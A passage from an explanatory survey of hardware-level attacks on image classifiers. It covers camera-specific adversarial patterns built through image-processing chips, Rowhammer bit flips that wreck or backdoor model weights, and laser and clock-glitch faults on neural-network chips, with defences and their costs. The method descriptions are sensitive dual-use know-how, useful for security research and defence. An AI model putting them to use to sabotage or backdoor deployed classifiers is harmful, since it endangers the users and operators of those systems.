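Software usually shrinks the finished picture before the classifier receives it, which can destroy a pattern or reveal one. Shrinking 1,920 by 1,200 pixels to 224 by 224 with the simplest method keeps about 2 per cent of the pixels. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) exploited this by altering raw data so that the ISP's full-size picture looked normal but the shrunken one showed something else.

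### Imitating a closed processor

To design a pattern for one camera, an attacker needs to know how each change in the raw data affects the classifier's answer. Manufacturers keep the workings of their ISP chips secret, and many of the chips' processing steps have no usable gradient. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the chip and calculated gradients through that network.

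Engineers had already used such stand-ins for a harmless purpose. *Learning Instance-Specific Parameters of Black-Box Models Using Differentiable Surrogates* (2024) describes how Tseng and colleagues imitated an ISP at many settings, then used the stand-in's gradients to find the best settings for a task. *ReconfigISP* (2021) trains a separate stand-in for each step that has no gradient of its own. Phan and colleagues instead imitated the whole chip at once. Their stand-in fills in the missing colours by simple averaging, then applies a network trained to match the chip's real output.

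A stand-in can produce nearly the same output as the real chip and still mislead the attacker, because the attack depends on slopes, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, x and x + 0.01 × sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1 while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2. In one attack on a picture of a snowbird, the classifier labelled the image "Shetland" with 83 per cent confidence when the stand-in processed it, but still labelled it "snowbird" when the real chip did.

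Phan and colleagues improved their stand-in for the chip by attacking it, running the altered raw pictures through the real chip and training the stand-in further on the results. This taught it how the chip treats the kind of change an attacker would make. After an attack made with the retrained stand-in, the classifier labelled the real chip's output for a picture of a snowbird "Shetland" with 89 per cent confidence. The attacker doesn't need to know how the chip works, but does need full knowledge of the classifier and a copy of the chip that accepts chosen raw data.

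### Fooling one camera and sparing another

The attack starts with a raw picture x and searches for a change d that solves

minimise L(A(x + d), t) + λ × L(B(x + d), B(x))

where no value in d may exceed a fixed bound. A(x) and B(x) are the probabilities that the classifier gives each label behind cameras A and B, t is the chosen wrong label, and L is the usual loss for classifiers. The first term is small when camera A's picture produces the wrong label. The second is small when camera B's picture produces the same probabilities as before. λ sets the balance between them, and Phan and colleagues set it to 1. Each further camera to be spared adds another term like the second.

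Suppose the picture shows a black swan and t is "plane". The first term falls from 3.0 to 0.1 as the probability of "plane" behind camera A rises from 0.05 to 0.90. Suppose also that the classifier behind camera B originally gave "black swan" 0.95 and "plane" 0.05. The second term is 0.20 if those probabilities stay the same and 0.90 if they shift to 0.40 and 0.60, so the search avoids changes that would also fool the classifier behind camera B.

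In the CVPR version, the program alternates between lowering the first term and lowering the second, which Phan and colleagues found more effective than lowering the sum. But the preprint, which describes only the sum, has identical success rates for the ISP attacks, so those figures don't show how much the alternation helped.

### Results for four processors

For the first test, the researchers photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and added the computed changes to the raw data. They used two commercial ISPs made for cars, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, and two simple software ISPs. One software ISP only fills in the missing colours, and the other also applies a bilateral filter afterwards. The researchers had trained the classifier, a ResNet-101, further on the ISPs' pictures so that it worked with all four.

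Where the attacked ISP is the one in use, the results show the percentage of pictures that received the chosen wrong label. Elsewhere, they show the percentage that received any wrong label. The figure before each arrow is for attacks designed without regard to the other ISPs, and the figure after it is for attacks designed to avoid fooling them.

| Attack designed for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Colour filling and filter | Colour filling only |
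|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5 → 92.2 | 28.4 → 4.3 | 31.3 → 0.0 | 39.7 → 0.0 |
| Mali C71 | 34.3 → 4.8 | 94.4 → 93.8 | 14.5 → 0.0 | 18.7 → 0.0 |
| Colour filling and filter | 29.8 → 4.7 | 18.9 → 4.5 | 97.3 → 97.3 | 94.3 → 0.0 |
| Colour filling only | 25.2 → 4.8 | 23.3 → 4.2 | 40.4 → 0.0 | 98.2 → 98.2 |

Most patterns designed for one commercial chip failed on the other, even when the attack did not try to spare the other image signal processors (ISPs). Trying to spare them lowered the attack's success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. No pattern fooled the classifier through either of the two software ISPs, probably because the search could use their exact gradients instead of relying on a model that imitates them.

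The often-quoted 92 per cent success rate is for the Myriad 2 and counts only whether the attack fooled the chosen camera. Phan and colleagues also define a stricter measure, under which every other camera must keep its original answer, with its confidence within 0.15 of the original. They report more than 87 per cent in the results, apparently by this measure, but more than 90 per cent in the conclusion.

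The size of the changes is hard to judge because the main text doesn't give the bit depth of the raw data. The bound was 2,000 units of raw brightness, which is 3 per cent of the range for 16-bit data but nearly half of it for 12-bit data. The preprint calls the changes imperceptible at this bound, but the CVPR version leaves the word out.

An attacker would have to rewrite the data between the sensor and the ISP to do this, although Phan and colleagues call it a physical attack. Radio interference there mostly corrupts or destroys whole rows instead of setting chosen values. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated an attack closer to what interference can do. Their search chose only the positions and widths of a fixed number of corrupted stripes, and the corrupted data passed through a simulated ISP before reaching an object tracker.

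### A scene that fools one lens

In the second test, the researchers added the pattern to the picture on the monitor, so it had to pass through the lens, the sensor and the ISP. The stand-in now imitated this whole path. Both cameras used the same ARM ISP and differed only in the lens. One had a commercial Fujinon lens and the other a Cooke triplet, a simple three-element design that the researchers had made in plastic. They allowed changes of up to 20/255 per pixel, instead of the usual 8/255, because the camera weakens the pattern.

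The pattern for the Fujinon lens produced the chosen label in 90.7 per cent of cases and misled the classifier behind the triplet in 4.5 per cent. The pattern for the triplet produced the chosen label in 91.5 per cent of cases and misled the classifier behind the Fujinon in 5.2 per cent. The two patterns had different textures, and Phan and colleagues think each exploits the level of detail that its lens transmits best.

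This is stronger evidence of a physical threat than the raw-data test, but the conditions were easy for the attacker. The camera stood on a tripod, lined up with the centre of the monitor. The paper reports no test from another distance or angle, where the pattern would reach the sensor at a different size. The two lenses were also very different, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could make a pattern that works through only one of two similar commercial lenses.

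An attacker might want a pattern to fool only one kind of camera so that it is harder to discover. If a pattern on a poster misled only one model of car, an investigator who photographed the poster with a phone and ran the same classifier on the photo would find nothing wrong.

### Is it a fault?

Guesmi and colleagues classify this attack as "imaging device manipulation", alongside the rolling-shutter attack on the coffee mug. But in the displayed-scene test, nobody manipulates the camera and no part of it is broken. The car industry defines a fault as an abnormal condition, and by that definition the test involves no fault.

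A rolling shutter also works as designed, but the bands it produces exist only in the picture. Phan and colleagues' pattern is displayed on the monitor, and the camera records it about as well as anything else. The attack is therefore closer to a printed picture with pixel noise than to a cracked lens. It is only a borderline case of a non-software fault, included because whether the pattern does harm depends on the camera's hardware. The raw-data version is pixel noise added one stage earlier.

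Some new cameras use a neural network as part of the ISP. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious supplier could train this network to paint plausible background over anyone wearing a cloak with a certain repeated pattern. In tests, the altered pictures always evaded a person detector and deceived 73 per cent of volunteers. This is a backdoor in software, so it isn't a physical fault either, but it also changes the picture before any classifier receives it.

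### Robust on files, weaker behind a camera

A classifier that resists pixel noise added to finished image files may still fail on images from a real camera, because the camera can turn a small change in the scene into a larger change in the file.

Phan and colleagues tested their attack on a ResNet-152 that other researchers had hardened with adversarial training and built-in noise reduction. They limited the change on the monitor to 16/255. The classifier's developers had reported that attacks on image files succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time at this bound, but through the camera the attack succeeded in up to 58.2 per cent of cases. The two rates come from different experiments and are only roughly comparable, but the lens and ISP had amplified the pattern beyond 16/255, so the classifier faced changes its training didn't cover.

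Testing with only one camera can also make a classifier or detector look safer than it is. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues had a volunteer carry printed patches meant to hide people from the detector YOLOv5. One previously published patch hid the volunteer in 35 per cent of photographs from a Canon camera but in none from an iPhone, so a test with only the iPhone would have made the detector look immune to it.

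Wei and colleagues then designed a patch to work on all cameras, whereas Phan and colleagues had designed patterns to fool only one. They trained a model to stand in for the ISP, with six adjustable settings for tone and noise reduction. They alternated between changing the patch to make the detector fail and changing the ISP settings to help the detector. The final patch fooled the detector in 90 to 100 per cent of the 20 photographs taken with each of six cameras.

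In their comparisons, the contest between the two programs mattered more than the simulated ISP by itself. The patch averaged 70.0 per cent without an ISP and 68.3 per cent with an ISP whose settings varied at random, but 95.8 per cent with the contest.

The ISP did not consistently weaken attacks in Wei and colleagues' digital tests, although they describe it as a "natural defender" against them. The earlier patch hid 19.7 per cent of people without ISP processing and between 22.9 and 38.3 per cent under four ISP settings. Some of the rise isn't due to the patch's design, because a patch of random noise also hid more people under those settings.

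### Image processing as a defence

Developers have long tried to clean pictures before classifying them. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists three simple methods for driving systems: replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, storing brightness at fewer levels, and randomly resizing or padding the picture.

*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) uses image signal processors (ISPs) to remove adversarial changes from a picture. One network estimates the raw data from the finished picture. A learned ISP and a conventional one each turn that estimate into a new picture, and the defense blends the two 70 to 30. The networks are trained on real raw photographs, so the conversion tends to drop changes that a sensor would not produce.

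A ResNet-101 with this defence correctly classified 66.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures to which a strong attack had added pixel noise of up to 4/255, compared with 50.1 per cent for the best rival method. Training the networks on synthetic raw data lowered accuracy to 47.3 per cent, so the detail in real sensor data matters.

Against an attack designed to get round this type of defence, accuracy was 38.9 per cent. No rival exceeded 6.4 per cent, but the defence still failed on most pictures. It also relies partly on a conventional ISP that has no gradient, an obstacle that Phan and colleagues overcame with their stand-ins. Felix Heide is an author of both papers, but the defence paper doesn't report an attack with a stand-in tuned in this way.

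In Wei and colleagues' tests, adversarial training cut their patch's success on real cameras from 95.8 per cent to zero and lowered the detector's average precision on ordinary pictures by less than one point. But the retrained detector scored 96.3 per cent on pictures with the patch and only 84.6 per cent without it. It had probably learned that the patch marks a person, in which case a new kind of patch might still work.

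### Sensor noise as a disguise

*ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) disguises AI-made pictures as photographs to fool classifiers that judge whether a picture is real. It weakens the traces left by the image generator, converts the picture into estimated raw data, adds noise like a sensor's, and runs the result through a learned ISP. It processes 1,000 pictures in 32 seconds, without searching against the classifier.

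Against one such classifier, the attack succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time with the ISP step and 62.7 per cent without it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the way an ISP blends noise into a picture, as in a real photograph. But the ISP step also made the overall change to the picture nearly three times as large, which could explain part of the gain.

They also argue that real photographs stand out because their noise grows with brightness. In their own tests, such noise succeeded only 46.3 per cent of the time, while noise unrelated to brightness succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The result shows that an ISP can turn untargeted noise into a more effective disguise, but it is little evidence about ordinary classifiers, which don't look for traces of a camera.

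### Reading the raw data directly

Some recent detectors don't use a conventional ISP, mostly for reasons unrelated to attacks. Li and Li (2026) note in *FreqAdapt* that ISPs were designed for human viewing and that raw data hold more information in bad weather and low light. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) reports that detectors trained together with their image processing generally outperform those that use a separate ISP on both ordinary and degraded images.

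Replacing the closed image-processing chip with a learned model can let developers train the whole path against attacks. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) applies similar training to software that brightens dark pictures, adding harmful noise to raw data and training on the processed results. But an attacker who obtains the learned model's weights can compute exact gradients and no longer needs a stand-in for the chip.

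## Bit flips in the memory that holds the model

An attacker who flips a few bits in the memory that holds a classifier's weights changes the classifier itself, so every later image goes through a model that the developers didn't test.

### How reading memory can change it

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes each row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each time a program reads a row, the voltage on that row's control line switches, which slightly speeds up the leak in nearby rows. If the program reads the row often enough, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge before the next refresh that its bit flips.

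Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeated reads can flip bits in nearby cells of ordinary memory modules, an effect now called Rowhammer. They found it in 110 of the 129 modules tested, including all those made in 2012 and 2013, according to the summary *RowHammer* (2016). Smaller cells interfere with each other more easily. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite earlier tests in which the number of reads needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in older DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in low-power LPDDR4.

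Rowhammer is a hardware fault that software triggers. The attacker's program only reads memory it has permission to read and never writes to the weights. The bits flip because charge leaks between memory cells, so the same program may flip no bits on a more resistant chip. The model's file on disk stays intact, so reloading the model restores the original weights.

### What one flip does to a weight

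The harm from a bit flip depends on how the computer stores the number. In an 8-bit integer, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 3 is stored as 00000011. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. If the lowest bit flips instead, 3 becomes 2.

The program multiplies each stored integer by the layer's step size. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, the step is 0.5/127, about 0.004, and the flip from 3 to −125 moves the weight from 0.012 to −0.49. That is a big change for one weight, but the layer already contains weights of similar magnitude to the new value.

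A single bit flip can change a 32-bit floating-point number by many orders of magnitude. The number consists of a sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set the scale, and 23 bits for the digits. For 0.5, the stored exponent is 126 (01111110 in binary), which means a scale of 2¹²⁶⁻¹²⁷, or 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 254 and the number to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes 0.5 only to about 0.50000006. In the 16-bit format that many graphics cards use, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

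The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so a flip in that bit can enlarge such a weight only by changing the memory cell from 0 to 1.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found in simulation that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to break a floating-point ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier. They therefore concentrated on models with integer weights, which are harder to attack.

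### Searching for the bits that matter

Their search resembles the pixel-noise attack, with stored bits in place of pixels:

maximise L(model with bits B′, x, t), where B′ differs from the original bits B in at most N places

Here x is a small sample of pictures, and t is the unaltered model's predictions for them. The attacker therefore doesn't need correct labels, but the attack is white-box.

The program first calculates how strongly each bit affects the loss. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps and flipping the lowest bit moves it by one, so the top bit's gradient is 128 times as large as the lowest bit's. In each layer, the program flips the bit with the largest gradient, provided that the flip goes in the direction that raises the loss. It measures the new loss and restores the bit. After trying every layer, it keeps the flip that raised the loss the most,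 recalculates the gradients and repeats the search.

Flipping 13 chosen bits out of the 93.5 million weight bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.5 per cent (69.8 per cent before conversion to integers) to about 0.1 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. The 13 is the median of five runs. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. ResNet-50 needed 11 chosen flips, and the older AlexNet needed 17.

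Rakin and colleagues think an error in an early layer grows as later layers multiply it. In a VGG-16 classifier for CIFAR-10, 20 bit flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10 per cent, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85 per cent. They warn that this explanation may be too simple for other networks, and in ResNets the harmful bits were spread more evenly across layers.

### DeepHammer and real memory

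Rakin and colleagues assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. A real memory module has weak cells only in certain places, and each usually flips in only one direction. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) built these limits into the search in *DeepHammer*. They first tested which cells of their module could flip, then limited the search to weight bits they could place on those cells.

These are the results for some of their 8-bit image classifiers, with accuracy in per cent:

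| Classifier | Pictures | Before | After | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 90.70 | 10.92 | 21 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.24 | 10.82 | 13 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.52 | 0.19 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.56 | 0.17 | 23 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 72.01 | 0.19 | 2 |

ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with 13 in the earlier simulation, probably in part because the attack could not flip many of the best bits. On a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, the physical attack on VGG-16 worked with three different sets of bits and took 66 to 96 seconds each time. Extra flips outside the chosen set reduced the damage, so the researchers had to avoid disturbing other weak cells.

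The damaged classifiers gave almost every picture the same label rather than guessing at random, and Yao and colleagues found that they could choose the label. With 18 bit flips, they made ResNet-20 put 99.63 per cent of the test pictures into one chosen class.

The memory module tested was unusually easy to attack, with about 600,000 weak cells. Assuming only one in a thousand of these cells existed, the attack still worked on two of four classifiers but failed on ResNet-20 and VGG-16. ResNet-20 has so few weights that its important bits rarely land on a weak cell.

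### One flip in graphics memory

Most large classifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In 2025, Lin and colleagues tested three Nvidia GPUs by hammering four sections of memory on each for 30 hours per section. They found eight weak cells on the A6000, a workstation card, but none on the A100, a data-centre card, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

Eight were enough. The researchers ran five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights on the A6000, causing one flip at a time. Because each weight takes up exactly two bytes, a given weak cell always hits the same bit position, whichever weight is stored there. Accuracy is in per cent:

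| Classifier | Before | One flip in the top exponent bit | One flip in a digit bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| Inception v3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts, in each of which the researchers moved the model so that a different weight sat on the weak cell. Eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of the original accuracy on average. Unlike DeepHammer, this attack needs no search for a sensitive weight, only a cell in the right position. None of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format lost little accuracy.

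### Backdoors that depend on the memory chip

A backdoored classifier is harder for its owner to spot than one that gives every picture the same label, because it works normally until a picture contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In their slides, Li and colleagues illustrate this with speed-limit signs that are all classified as stop signs once they carry the trigger.

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes an earlier attack, TBT. It picked neurons in the last layer that strongly affected the answer, flipped bits to change their weights, and designed a trigger to activate them. Suppose a flip doubles one such weight from 0.75 to 1.5. If the neuron's value is 0.5 on ordinary pictures, the target label's score rises by less than 0.4, which rarely matters. If the trigger raises the neuron's value to 20, the score rises by 15.

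TBT needed 84 bit flips on ResNet-20. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng et al., USENIX Security 2025) presented OneFlip, an attack that needs one. On average, across floating-point classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, road signs and ImageNet, 99.6 per cent of pictures with the trigger got the attacker's label, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06 per cent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reported similar results for integer models, with 98.9 per cent average success and no average loss of accuracy.

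Hammering rarely flips only the chosen bit. In August 2026, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, tested OneFlip on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. They used a floating-point VGG-16 that had 93.34 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the attack. These are the results in per cent:

| Memory module | Pages of memory with weak cells | Accuracy after OneFlip | Trigger success |
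|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| Micron | 36.7 | 52.5 | 85.6 |
| Samsung | 60.9 | 66.7 | 70.1 |

The accidental flips made the attack easy to detect, since an owner would notice accuracy that low. Roy and colleagues hammered each page for 500 refresh cycles to get the same flips every time. Longer hammering flips more cells, so a shorter attack might have caused fewer accidental flips.

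The ROBBIN attack uses the accidental flips. It takes a map of a memory module's weak cells, tries different pages of memory for each part of the model, and keeps the placements where all the resulting flips together strengthen the backdoor without lowering accuracy too much. On the integer ResNet-20, 70 to 86 flips lowered accuracy from 90.7 to an average of 85.4 per cent, and the model gave about 90 per cent of triggered pictures the attacker's label. The integer VGG-16 needed 201 to 434 flips, and its accuracy fell from 93.6 to about 91.4 per cent.

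Much of the attack's success comes from the trigger alone, a square of 10 by 10 pixels on a 32 by 32 image. With no bits flipped, it still had a success rate of 62 per cent against the integer ResNet-20 and 49 per cent against the floating-point version. The flips therefore account for less than half of the reported success on ResNet-20.

*BridgeHammer* (2026) applies the same idea to memory that a processor shares with its built-in graphics unit, and also fits the backdoor to one particular module.

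### Attacks without knowing the weights

All the integer attacks so far required knowing the weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented CoarseHammer, which needs only the model's architecture.

The attack relies on the size of the biases in integer models. Biases are the constants that a layer adds to its results, and they usually have 32 bits, while the weights have 8. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit bias of 3 changes it to −2,147,483,645, whereas the same flip in an 8-bit number would give −125. The layer adds each bias to every output of one channel, so flipping a high bit pushes the whole channel to its minimum or maximum for every picture.

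Abumandour and colleagues tested six small networks, five of them image classifiers, in which 8-bit numbers made up 90.3 to 99.8 per cent of the stored bits. Random flips therefore nearly always hit an ordinary 8-bit weight, and 64 flips barely changed the typical accuracy of five of the six networks. When the random flips were confined to the 32-bit numbers, accuracy fell to guessing level within 32 flips in at least 89.8 per cent of simulated runs on each network. The old finding that integer models tolerate random flips therefore holds only for flips spread over the whole model.

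They then attacked classifiers on a real desktop computer. Accuracy is in per cent, and the figures after the attack are medians:

| Classifier | Before | After | Guessing | Average flips that hit a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 3.9 |

The first three sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and MobileNetV1 chooses between two answers.

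Memory with few weak cells is also easier to attack if the attacker can flip any bit of a bias. Suppose that one cell in 100 million is weak and the attacker has checked one gibibyte, which is 262,144 pages. If the attack needs one exact bit, the chance that any of these pages has a weak cell in the right position is 262,144/100,000,000, or about 0.3 per cent. If any of about 1,100 positions on a page will do, the expected number of suitable cells rises to 2.9, and the chance of finding at least one is about 95 per cent. Abumandour and colleagues calculated chances of 94.8 to 100 per cent for their networks.

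An attacker can also flip a bit outside the model. *FrameFlip*, described in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flips one bit in a code library that programs such as PyTorch and TensorFlow share, and it made four kinds of image classifier useless. Here too, most flips are harmless. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in such a library in turn. Only 85 reversals lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and another 148 made the program crash or hang.

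### What the attacker still needs

The attacker must run a program on the machine that holds the model, and the program and the model must share memory. This can happen on cloud services that rent one machine to several customers. On GPUs, customers would have to take turns on the same card with their data in the same section of memory. Lin and colleagues note that cloud services can prevent this by using Nvidia's option to split a card's memory between customers or by giving each customer a whole card.

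A car's computer is a less likely target. It normally runs only the manufacturer's software, and somebody who could install a program there might have easier ways to cause harm. DeepHammer, ROBBIN and CoarseHammer ran on desktop computers, so their results are weak evidence about cars. According to the OneFlip project's page, *What Are the Prerequisites?*, to use a backdoor the attacker must also be able to get pictures with the trigger to the model.

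Error-correcting memory is the main hardware obstacle to these attacks. It stores extra check bits with each group of data bits, which let it correct one wrong bit per group and detect two. If more than two are wrong, it may flip a correct bit by mistake. The A6000 has error correction, but Lin and colleagues attacked it with the feature off, as it normally is. Several newer types of graphics memory have correction built into the chip, and this may have hidden flips on the A100.

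*GPUThor* (2026) presents irregular hammering patterns intended to defeat error correction on GPUs. *GPUBreach* (2026) assumes that error correction is off and describes an attack that flips bits in the tables controlling access to graphics memory. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gets unrestricted access to that memory, including any model in it, and doesn't need to flip weights one at a time.

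### Defences and their costs

Memory can have built-in defences against bit flips. DDR4 modules typically refresh the rows next to any row that a program reads unusually often, but attackers have found read patterns that avoid triggering this defence. The DDR5 standard includes a more exact count of reads for each row, which requires new chips.

Yan and colleagues protect the model by inserting random dummy operations that shift the positions of important bits, so that a carefully chosen flip becomes a random one. The defence does not reduce accuracy, and they describe the added delay and storage as minimal. Abumandour and colleagues argue that it would not stop CoarseHammer, which works with random flips in the biases, but they did not test this.

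DeepDyve runs a small second model and repeats the calculation when the two disagree. In a test with 20 bit flips in each model, it flagged nearly every input but could not correct the answers, because the repeated calculation used the same damaged weights. Limiting each layer's output to its normal range didn't help either, since integer models already do this.

Roy and colleagues suggest keeping the model out of weak memory pages. On the Micron module, this restored the integer ResNet-20's accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent and reduced the trigger's success to what the patch achieves alone. However, the owner must first find the weak cells and give up the memory around them.

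*BARE-AI* describes counters built into the AI chip that track each layer's activity, such as how many of its outputs are zero. A small on-chip program compares the readings with normal ones, finds the affected layer and resets weights that look abnormal. This method detected up to 98 per cent of attacks on image models and brought their accuracy back close to normal. The overhead figures come from a chip design, not a manufactured chip.

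These are the reported costs, including those that Yan and colleagues collected for DeepDyve, for NeuroPots, which uses decoy weights to attract and reveal flips, and for BIN, which stores some weights in a single bit:

| Defence | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Error correction on the A6000 | 6.5% of memory, 3–10% slower |
| DeepDyve | 9.1% more computation |
| NeuroPots | 9.7% more time, 1.4% of accuracy |
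| BIN | 4.1% of accuracy |
| Avoiding weak pages | 7.1–60.9% of memory, depending on the module |
| BARE-AI | Under 3% more energy, under 4% more chip area, about 10% slower |

The overhead of error correction grows with each additional flip it has to correct, while the overhead of BARE-AI's counters stays the same. But the counters have to be built into the chip, whereas the owner of an A6000 can switch error correction on.

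Rakin and colleagues trained a network with one harmful flip in each batch, but this adversarial training did not make it more robust. They attribute this to the number of bits, since a network that learns to tolerate some flips still has millions of other bits that could be flipped. Yao and colleagues found that protecting the most harmful bits would also help little. They repeated the search ten times, each time excluding the bits already found, and the attack hardly weakened.

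## Faults forced during the chip's calculation

Besides flipping bits in the stored model, an attacker can disturb the chip while it calculates. In 1997, cryptographers showed that a fault during encryption can reveal a secret key, as Breier and Hou (2022) recount in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* Researchers have since tried the same methods on chips that run neural networks.

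### Four ways to disturb a calculation

A chip's clock is a regular electrical signal whose ticks set when the chip stores the result of each step. Between ticks, signals have to pass through the chip's circuits and settle. An extra or early tick cuts this time short, so the chip stores an unfinished result or skips an instruction. A short dip in the supply voltage has a similar effect because it slows the signals, so they haven't settled when the next tick comes. Either disturbance may also make the chip fetch the wrong data if it happens during a memory read.

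An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil next to the chip induces brief currents in the wiring. These currents delay signals, mainly in one part of the chip. Laser light releases charge in the silicon where it lands and can change single bits. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* that if a changed bit belongs to an instruction, the chip may carry out a different instruction or none at all.

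A fault can also change a number without skipping an instruction. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) disturbed a chip with a pulse as it loaded a pixel with value 73 into a register, a small storage location that still held the previous pixel's value, 54. Afterwards the register held 0. A skipped instruction would have left the 54 in place, so the pulse must have corrupted the number itself.

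### From one neuron to a whole loop

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) aimed a laser at a cheap microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, while it ran a tiny neural network. They targeted the activation functions, which transform each neuron's sum before the next layer uses it. ReLU, the most common one, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The laser made the chip skip one instruction, so the program ran on into the code for negative sums and the neuron always output zero. For the sigmoid function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1, the laser made the chip skip a minus sign, so an output of 0.88 would become 0.12.

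One faulty neuron rarely changes the label. Breier and colleagues simulated these faults in the last layer before the output of a handwritten-digit classifier. To get a wrong label more than half the time, they had to disturb at least half of that layer's neurons, or three quarters if it used ReLU.

Gaine and colleagues found that a single fault can do far more damage if it hits an instruction that controls a loop. They used a microcontroller that classified small pictures of clothing, and its first layer applied 32 filters in a loop. If the chip skipped the jump back to the start of the loop, it never computed the remaining filters. A laser fault at the first filter cut accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level of guessing. In simulation, losing almost half of the filters had little effect, possibly because the first ones had already captured most of the useful detail.

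### Why the last step is so exposed

After the last layer, a short piece of code picks the label with the highest score. Many programs first convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of a label = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

The program calculates the exponentials in a loop, one label at a time, and adds them up as it goes. Suppose a road-sign classifier has three labels and gives a picture of a stop sign the scores 1, 3 and 2. A fault then makes the chip leave the loop after the first label:

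| Label | Score | exp(score) | Normal probability | Value stored after the fault | Probability after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Stop | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier now labels the image a speed limit with complete certainty, although all three scores were correct. It would give any other image the same label. An error in an early layer can fade as later layers process it, but no layer follows this step.

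Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022) attacked softmax with clock faults on an 8-bit microcontroller in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, did the same on a 32-bit chip. They also attacked classifiers with only two labels, which use a single sigmoid output, by making the chip skip the minus sign. Accuracy is in per cent:

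| Network | Ten labels, before | Ten labels, after | Two labels, before | Two labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network (digits) | 95.88 | 16.09 | 100 | 1.20 |
| InceptionNet | 91.66 | 10.61 | 96.25 | 1.10 |
| ResNet | 88.38 | 10.92 | 91.00 | 4.40 |
| VGGNet | 93.30 | 10.00 | 90.45 | 1.75 |

The last three networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs in the ten-label test and pictures of cats and dogs in the two-label test. The two-label classifiers did far worse than random guessing because the missing minus sign reversed nearly every answer.

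Leaving the loop early always favours labels at the start of the list. In *Derailed* (2024), Ordoñez and Yang gained more choice over the label by disturbing the last layer while it was calculating the scores. They ran ImageNet classifiers on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Their accelerator calculates the 1,000 scores in order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of the fault determines which labels it affects. The fault raises some of those scores so much that one of them is usually the highest. For the most vulnerable of three classifiers, 93 per cent of pictures received a label from the chosen group of 16, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

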